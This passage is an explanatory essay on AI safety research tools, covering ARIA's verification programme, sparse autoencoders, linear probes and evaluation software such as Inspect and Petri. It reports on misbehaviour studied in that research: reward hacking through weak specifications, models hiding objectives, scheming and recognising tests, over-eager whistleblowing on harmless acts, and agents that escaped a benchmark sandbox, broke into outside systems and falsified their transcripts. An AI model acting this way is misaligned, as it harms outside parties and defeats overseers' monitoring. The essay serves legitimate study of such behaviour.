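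The call suggested several targets at the boundaries of networks, including a new server for SSH, the system that administrators use to log in to remote computers. ARIA's short description of the winning projects mentions containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices, but not a firewall. Work was due to start on 1 September 2026, so the first eight-week cycle should have ended in late October. By November ARIA had not posted any results on its programme page.

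### Did the frontier models supply what ARIA expected?

For proof search, they did so within a year. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's Claude model proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude worked on the compiled code, which processors run, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026), the proofs ran to 180 million lines.

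Three weeks later, Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (2026) announced that Google DeepMind's AI agents had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proof covered a test program for one-to-one messages, not Signal's whole library. Even so, paying a separate team £18 million to develop proof search would probably have been a waste.

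The evidence is weaker for the other abilities in the cancelled plan, which were describing complicated physical systems mathematically and training controllers that are easy to verify. A processor manual and a program's instructions largely determine what the program does, whereas a power grid also depends on weather, ageing equipment and how people behave. Proofs about Signal therefore don't show that frontier AI can write a trustworthy mathematical model of a grid. Dalrymple had said only that "many" of the abilities would arrive by default, and nobody in the programme now has the job of supplying the rest.

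By the same argument, companies may not need the toolkit ARIA is building if frontier models can already verify important software with existing tools. DeepMind wrote its proofs in Lean, an existing language for proofs that computers can check.

Ammann has two answers. The first is that today's proof tools were designed for people, while ARIA's would let many AI agents work on one enormous proof at once and reject any change that broke it. The second is that the toolkit should also handle systems that mix software, physics, chance and neural networks. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind most modern databases. The second answer is stronger, because it concerns problems that the recent proofs of code did not cover.

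But ARIA's first demonstrations will be mostly about code as well. The original plan was for the application teams to use the programme's own tools, but in SoTA Letters, Ammann invited teams to use "whatever AI and tooling you can get your hands on". A team could produce an excellent verified component with Lean and a commercial AI model, and ARIA would still not know whether its own theory and software had been worth building. The better test is whether teams choose the toolkit when they can use others.

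### The case for starting with security

Speed is the most obvious advantage. A software team can have its work attacked and fix it within eight weeks, while a power grid operator would probably take years to trust an AI controller. Attackers are also using AI to find flaws, so better defences are useful now. ARIA argues that verification can favour the defender. An attacker needs an input that makes a program do something its designers didn't intend, and if a proof rules out all such behaviour, no such input exists.

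The programme also has a better test of use than EBRAINS, which counted accounts and institutions. ARIA calls adoption by people such as infrastructure operators the "ultimate test of success". It won't fund a project with no plausible route to deployment, and if a team has taken no steps towards deployment within a year of finishing, ARIA may give the commercial rights to someone else. But the call sets no target for how many organisations must install a component, so ARIA will have to judge how much adoption is enough.

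Proofs are also harder to cheat than ordinary tests. AI systems sometimes learn to "reward hack", which means getting a high score without doing the task. A program can pass a hundred tests by handling only those hundred cases, but a proof has to cover every case.

An AI system can still cheat if the specification is weak. For example, a specification might require a program to return a list of names in alphabetical order but not require the list to contain the original names. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. An AI system might also exploit a bug in the proof checker, so ARIA has invited teams to verify the checkers. People therefore need to check specifications instead of code, and Ammann accepts that doing this well for large systems "remains genuinely hard".

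### A firewall is a long way from safe AI

A firewall's specification covers which messages may pass, not what happens after they arrive. If an AI system has permission to send instructions to a water plant, even a perfect firewall will let a harmful instruction through. The programme originally aimed for a guarantee about the effects of the AI system's actions, which a verified firewall doesn't provide.

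Verification has limits even as a defence against hackers. ARIA excludes attacks that trick employees, exploit badly configured systems, compromise suppliers or use physical signals from a machine. It estimates that the remaining attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, which is a large sum worldwide. Preventing all of them would still leave most of the damage.

The projects on containing AI agents are closer to the original mission. A verified barrier could stop an agent from reaching files or networks outside its permissions, whatever it was trying to do, without anyone having to define harm mathematically. This would improve safety, but it would not stop an agent from misleading the person who reads its answers.

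Ammann also acknowledges that the programme relies on progress in alignment elsewhere. Proofs remove the need to trust AI agents blindly, but people still want those agents to help write the specifications and world models, where mistakes are hard to spot. One open question Ammann lists is whether frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

### Tools that also train more capable models

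In the first thesis, Dalrymple planned to keep the machine-learning work secret because success "would substantially facilitate AI misuse". A method for making AI follow a specification exactly would also work for someone with a harmful specification. The tooling would be public from the start, partly so that rival countries could check each other's proofs.

By November 2025 Dalrymple saw another use for the public tools. Frontier companies want difficult new tasks to train their models on, and he hoped they would use the toolkit for this. Better models would then make the toolkit more valuable, which he called "a win-win".

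Training models to write proofs about software also carries a risk for a safety programme, because the models may well become better at programming in general, and perhaps at finding flaws to attack. ARIA's tasks might add little to this risk, since companies were already training models to write proofs. DeepMind's AlphaProof, for example, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. But if the tasks add little to what models can do, they also bring little of the benefit Dalrymple described. The toolkit's value for safety would then have to come from what people verify with it, which is another reason for ARIA to measure use.

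### How much time is left

The first thesis allowed up to 15 years. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Only months earlier, the group member with the earliest forecast had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

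Their main new evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and it is guessing that AI itself causes about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. The 2027 date is very uncertain, but a funder could doubt a plan that needs 15 years without accepting that date.

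A short timeline supports ARIA's decision to work in eight-week cycles on software that people already use. It fits less well with the larger hope in the second thesis, because Ammann expects the most important applications to come from other people after the programme closes at the end of 2027. AI agents could learn the toolkit quickly, since it is meant for them, but the people who run power grids and hospitals would still need time to approve and install whatever the agents had verified.

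## Shared tools for interpreting and evaluating AI models

Safeguarded AI relies on others to find out whether an AI agent can be trusted, and many of them also build tools. Interpretability researchers write software for looking inside neural networks, and evaluators write software that gives a model tasks and scores its performance. Sparse autoencoders are the most instructive case. Leading laboratories put much of their interpretability effort into them in 2023 and 2024, before anyone had thoroughly compared them with simpler methods.

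### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. In Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model that Google released in 2024, the list has 3,584 numbers. Researchers can read all of them, just as Jonas and Kording could read every transistor in their chip, but the numbers don't come with meanings.

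Early attempts to interpret neural networks by studying individual neurons, their basic units, went badly because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a model has more concepts than neurons and so stores concepts as overlapping patterns, each spread across many neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to separate the patterns again.

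1. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation into a much longer list of "features", for example 131,072 of them.
2. Training pushes nearly all of these to zero, so that perhaps ten to a hundred are active for any one token.
3. Its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the original activation. Each feature has its own fixed pattern, and the decoder adds up the patterns of the active features according to their strengths.
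4. A person or another AI model reads the passages in which a feature is most active and gives it a label, such as "baseball".

Training has to balance accuracy against simplicity. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) write the quantity to minimise as ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀. The first term measures how far the rebuilt activation x̂ is from the original x. The second adds a penalty of λ for each active feature, where ‖z‖₀ is the number of active features.

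Researchers can also steer a model by fixing a feature's strength at a high value while the model writes. In May 2024 Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and its Claude model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer.

SAEs are trained without a list of concepts to look for, so they might find concepts that no researcher had thought of, but there is also no correct list to check their features against. The builders of the BRAIN Initiative's cell census had the same problem, since they had to decide what counted as a cell type as they went along. Paulo and Belrose tested how stable an SAE's features are by training SAEs on the same data from different random starting points. In one experiment, with 131,000 features, only about 30% appeared in both SAEs. A list that changes this much between training runs may still be useful, but it can't be the only correct list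 of the model's concepts.

### What researchers built around it

Training SAEs for every layer of a model is expensive. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Gemma Scope* that this had limited research outside industry, and they released a ready-made set for Google's Gemma 2 models. The team, at Google DeepMind, trained more than 400 SAEs with about 15% of the computing used to train Gemma 2 9B. In December 2025, DeepMind released a second set, Gemma Scope 2, for the newer Gemma 3 models. This involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly nine times as much as the BRAIN Initiative's projects had produced in ten years.

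Most people look at these features through Neuronpedia, a website that Johnny Lin started in 2023 and runs with the non-profit Decode Research. Visitors can type in a sentence, see which features respond to which words, read the features' labels and try steering a model. Lin published the site's code in March 2025, so others could run the site if Decode Research stopped.

Anthropic's researchers use circuit tracing to study how features affect one another. They replace parts of a model with an approximation built from features, then draw a graph of which features led to a particular answer. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". The researchers said that the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In May 2025 Anthropic released open-source code, written by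 two members of its fellowship programme, for tracing circuits in public models. Decode Research added a way to explore the graphs on Neuronpedia.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is the closest American equivalent to EBRAINS in this field. Northeastern University runs it with $9 million from the US National Science Foundation. The largest open models need hundreds of gigabytes of memory, far more than most university laboratories have on their graphics chips. NDIF keeps such models loaded on its own computers, where many people can share one copy. A researcher uses NNsight, a free software package, to write an experiment, such as one that changes an activation at layer 40 and returns the model's answer. NDIF runs the experiment and sends back only the results.

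Like most research infrastructure, NDIF will still have users to support when its grant ends. It also can't host Claude, GPT-6 or Gemini, because their developers keep the parameters private. Researchers can use NDIF to learn how language models work in general, but a company deciding whether to release its newest model will have to do its own study of that model's internals.

### Two comparisons with simple methods

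Researchers had mostly judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations and how few features they needed to do it. Anyone can measure this, and researchers steadily improved on it, but it doesn't show whether the features help make a model safer. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, the DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope, tested SAEs on a task that people outside interpretability might care about and published the results in March 2025.

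The task was to recognise when a user's request to Gemma 2 9B had a harmful purpose, even if the user had added a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get past a model's safeguards. The team trained its detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks the detectors had not seen. Some of the test prompts were harmless but looked dangerous, such as a request to repeat an alarming sentence in capital letters.

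The comparison method was a linear probe, a very simple detector that multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total passes a threshold. It learns the weights from labelled examples. On the unfamiliar prompts, the probe scored 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A detector that used the best single SAE feature could not fit the training prompts well. A detector that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Smith and colleagues had expected it to do better on new prompts, because they thought a detector based on a few meaningful features would not pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

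The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. On the unfamiliar prompts, this probe scored 0.048 lower than the one trained on the original activations, so the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap between the single-feature detector and the probe.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison. It used 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope, so in theory the SAE had a feature for each one. For every concept, an AI model wrote 144 training examples, half of which contained it. The methods had to detect the concept in new passages and steer two Gemma 2 models to include it in their answers. Another AI model gave each steered answer three marks from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently.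 The overall score was the harmonic mean of these marks, so it was zero if any mark was zero.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of retraining | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
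| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

The difference-in-means method averages the activations for passages that contain a concept, subtracts the average for passages that don't, and uses the result as the concept's pattern. It beat the SAE at both tasks and took far less computation. Word counting, which doesn't involve looking inside the model, did as well at detection as a carefully chosen SAE feature. The test partly explains this, because passages that an AI model writes about a concept tend to contain telltale words, but it is still a poor result for an interpretability tool.

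Both teams depended on Gemma Scope, and Wu and colleagues also used Neuronpedia. These shared tools made it easy for outsiders to find out that SAEs had been oversold.

### The case for the defence

One defence is that the labels were bad. Neuronpedia's came from an automatic process that, as Wu and colleagues acknowledged, often described particular words and missed more abstract ideas. If the baseball feature is mislabelled as "numbers", steering with it will seem to fail. Jørgensen and Hansen tested this defence by labelling Gemma Scope's features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic. They looked for features that were active mainly in posts with a particular tag. Steering with these features scored close to LoRA on AxBench, but still below a simple prompt.

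This shows that many of the features behave as a good label describes. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag, whereas Wu and colleagues started with a concept and had to find a feature for it. A safety team usually also starts with a concept, such as harmful intent, and needs a feature that detects it, so an excellent feature for an unrelated concept like baseball is of little help. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" to the model and don't recommend it for products, although they think it is a good way for researchers to check what a feature means.

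A better defence of SAEs is that AxBench and the harmful-intent test gave the simple methods labelled examples of what they had to find, which nobody can supply for a problem they haven't thought of. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting known errors in the system that graded its answers, and challenged four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, some with the help of SAEs. The fourth could only talk to the model and had no access to its internals or training data. The same year, researchers at OpenAI used an SAE to study why a model trained to give bad advice on one subject began to misbehave on others. They found a feature associated with toxic characters and showed that it controlled much of the effect.

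Even Smith and colleagues found SAEs helpful for this kind of exploration. One of the SAE features that best separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones responded to question marks. All the questions were in the harmless set, so a detector could have scored well by detecting question marks. The researchers corrected the data before the final comparison, which helped the linear probe as well as the SAE.

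Other evidence has strengthened the case against SAEs. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that partly random SAEs came close to properly trained ones on several common measures, which suggests those measures were too easy to satisfy. This doesn't explain away the hidden-objective experiment, but exploratory tools are hard to evaluate because researchers remember the leads that worked.

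### How the laboratories changed course

In an early progress report, Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing basic research on them. After the harmful-intent results and similarly disappointing results from other groups, the team announced that it would give SAE research lower priority. Smith and colleagues wrote that SAEs were unlikely to transform the field and that researchers had probably overinvested in them. They advised those still working on SAEs to focus less on the trade-off between accuracy and number of features, and more on why SAEs failed at practical tasks.

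Improving that trade-off had become a goal in its own right, much as the Protein Structure Initiative's centres had pursued new structures that few biologists used. DeepMind's team found the problem itself, about a year and a half into the SAE boom, and published it, whereas the initiative needed a review panel to point out its problem seven years into the programme.

In December 2025 Nanda and Smith described a wider change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The DeepMind team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models and would now choose problems that mattered for safety, then measure progress on tasks where it could see whether a method worked. Later that month DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, the team's largest collection of SAEs, nine months after the team had concluded that too many people in the field were working on SAEs. The release shows that a team can finish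 a tool after losing confidence in the reason for building it, though other researchers may well find uses for this one, and most of the resources had probably already been spent.

Anthropic was slower to change. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey 2026, dated 3 December) describes the team's shift over the past year from trying to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them down into interpretable parts, towards work that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on catching misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning, and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues some basic research on how models think and generalise.

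Lindsey's main reason is that reading what a model writes may soon not be enough. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also has real incidents to investigate, in which its models attacked outside systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

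Both laboratories have postponed fully understanding neural networks, which would mean postponing their mission if that understanding was the goal. But their mission seems to have been making AI safe, since both teams explained their decisions in terms of safety, and full understanding was a means to that end that was taking too long. Their decisions still leave fewer people working on the deeper understanding that safety may eventually require, and an 18-month plan won't reveal that gap.

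### Reading neurons without an autoencoder

Each SAE is trained for a particular layer of a particular model, so a new model needs new SAEs, which take time and money to train. Gemma 3 came out in March 2025, and Gemma Scope 2, which provides SAEs for it, came out nine months later. Jørgensen and Hansen were still experimenting on Gemma 2 in May 2026, almost two years after its release. An older model is fine for studying SAEs, but by then there was little need to assess the safety of Gemma 2 itself.

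Some researchers now think the extra network was unnecessary. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons of early models. He helped find one of the original examples, an image model's circuit for cars that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, but now thinks he and his colleagues misread it. With ordinary improvements to the model's architecture, almost every neuron in its last layer became easy to interpret. He attributes much of the remaining mess to neurons that start by responding to one idea and then extend to related ones. For instance, one neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself".

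Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of the units his team examined have one main job and only 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of a model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models, tools and definitions, and Cammarata says the new one depends on where he draws the line between one job and two. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. A more formal companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also finds that neurons can be described concisely and that researchers can predict when they will fire. Goodfire sells interpretability, so it has a commercial interest in positive results. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI's chief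 executive had taken particular interest in Cammarata's work while OpenAI and Goodfire discussed an acquisition or partnership.

A test from outside Goodfire is more modest and probably more informative. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, tested ordinary neurons on tasks people had wanted SAEs to do. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than a classifier with labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find behaviour that someone had hidden in a model. If results like these hold up in frontier models, researchers could begin examining a new model on the day it is ready.

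Galison's warning that instruments contain theory applies here. Researchers built SAEs because of superposition, and if Cammarata is right, they used a great deal of computing to untangle something that was not badly tangled. The infrastructure has lasted better than the theory. Anthropic's October *Circuits Updates* (2026) announced an improved version of the "J-lens", a newer way of reading the concepts in a model's middle layers, with a demonstration on Neuronpedia. Lin had built the site so that people could look up what was going on inside a model, and they still want to do that whichever method they prefer. Work on SAEs also continues. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a new variant and calls SAEs a valuable tool.

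### From a scenario to a score

Evaluators study what a model does, so they don't need a theory of its neurons. In May 2024, the UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, free software for testing how models behave. The institute develops it with Meridian Labs, a non-profit. An evaluator could use Inspect to test, for example, whether an AI agent can break into a poorly protected computer.

1. The dataset holds the test cases. Each one has an instruction, such as "find the password stored on this machine", and the correct answer.
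2. The solver is the procedure for attempting a case. Here it lets the model type commands, shows it the results, and repeats until the model gives an answer or runs out of attempts.
3. The sandbox is an isolated computer where the commands run, so that the agent attacks only the practice machine.
4. The scorer compares the agent's answer with the correct one. For tasks without a single right answer, another AI model can do the marking.
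5. Inspect combines the scores and keeps a log of every message and command, so that people can check how the agent succeeded or failed.

With Inspect, an evaluator can run the same test on a different model by changing one setting. This makes Inspect far less vulnerable to new model releases than an SAE, although a test still loses its value once every model passes it. METR, which had written its own evaluation software, announced in January 2026 that it had switched to Inspect. Because METR already had a working alternative, its switch is good evidence of demand, and better evidence than any download count.

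Sandboxes have become a weak point in AI evaluation. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped from theirs and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published the same month, devotes a section to secure evaluation infrastructure.

Inspect runs tests that people have already written. Petri, which Anthropic built on top of Inspect and released in October 2025, also generates much of the test. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, for example that the model works for a company and comes across evidence of fraud. An AI model called the auditor then invents the details and plays the user. It makes up the results when the target model tries to read a file or send an email, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation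 to try something else. Another AI model, the judge, reads the conversation and scores it for deception, flattery, attempts to escape oversight and other behaviour. Researchers then read the conversations with the worst scores.

Anthropic first tried Petri with 111 situations on 14 models. Some models tried to report wrongdoing even when the supposed offence was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. Petri took minutes to produce conversations that a researcher might have needed days to set up and read. However, its auditor model may create an unrealistic situation, and its judge model may misinterpret what happened, so researchers do best to treat a score as a reason to read the conversation.

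### Did anyone act on the results?

The UK AI Security Institute used an early version of Petri to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025. Anthropic's audit of that model is also the best example of SAEs helping to assess a commercial product. During tests, the model sometimes said that it was probably being tested. Anthropic's researchers looked for SAE features that had grown more active during training, and found that some of those that grew most responded to fake or suspicious content. When they suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test and ran the tests again, it misbehaved more often in some of them. Neel Nanda of DeepMind, in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, lists this study among those that influenced his team's change of direction.

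Anthropic used a newer tool on Claude Opus 4.6, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). It is still an autoencoder, but it represents activations with ordinary sentences instead of a list of features. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is accurate. During the audit before Opus 4.6's release, these descriptions helped researchers trace the model's occasional, unexplained replies in Russian to faulty training data.

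The training requires only that the second copy can use the descriptions, not that they be true, so the two copies could in principle converge on a misleading code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with independent methods. They also released their source code and trained versions for popular open models.

In both audits the tool changed what Anthropic knew about a model, and in the second it revealed something engineers could fix. Neither audit led Anthropic to withhold the model. A test more clearly affected a release in May 2025, when Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed so readily. Anthropic released a later version after more training. Apollo found the scheming by watching the model's behaviour, not by reading its activations.

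Simple linear probes have gone further into everyday use than SAEs. Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind wrote in *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026) that their research had informed the probes Google runs on its public Gemini models to catch misuse. Smith and colleagues had earlier used probes as a baseline that they expected SAEs to beat. They were surprised by how well the probes worked and suggested using them for this sort of monitoring, which takes little compute. Probes may therefore have been the most practical result of DeepMind's SAE project.

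Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in apparently made no use of interpretability. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. The agents had looked for ways to falsify these records, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Henry searched METR's 91-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. A word search is crude evidence, but METR also wrote that it could not query the main model involved and that OpenAI had said its own researchers couldn't either, a problem that better software would not have solved.

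A simpler tool might have prevented the break-in. OpenAI concluded that its existing system for monitoring a model's written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day earlier, but the system wasn't running on those agents. By contrast, Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has put significant effort into investigating the company's own incidents, often to work out what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

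### When the model recognises the test

Evaluators want to know how a model will behave in real use. If the model can tell that it is being tested, good behaviour in the test may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Counting how often a model mentions a test is not enough, because it may suspect one without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their written descriptions to estimate how often Opus 4.6 suspected a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions showed suspicion in more than 5% of cases, compared with about 4% in ordinary conversations, where any sign of it was presumably a false alarm. In seven of those ten evaluations, the model never mentioned a test.

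Developers can make the test more convincing or try to remove the model's suspicion that it is being tested. The second version of Petri, which Anthropic released in January 2026, checks whether the auditor's invented details look realistic. Developers may have to keep improving this realism, because more capable models will probably detect smaller flaws. Suppressing a model's internal signs of suspicion, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, avoids this problem but alters the model. If the model then behaves badly, researchers have to work out whether they have revealed its normal behaviour or damaged it, a difficulty that Jørgensen and Hansen raised about steering in general.

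A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions had told the models they were in a simulation, but someone had misconfigured the test and connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A model that has learned to expect tests may take risks that it would avoid if it believed the consequences were real. Making tests more lifelike will not necessarily help, because real situations will then look more like tests.
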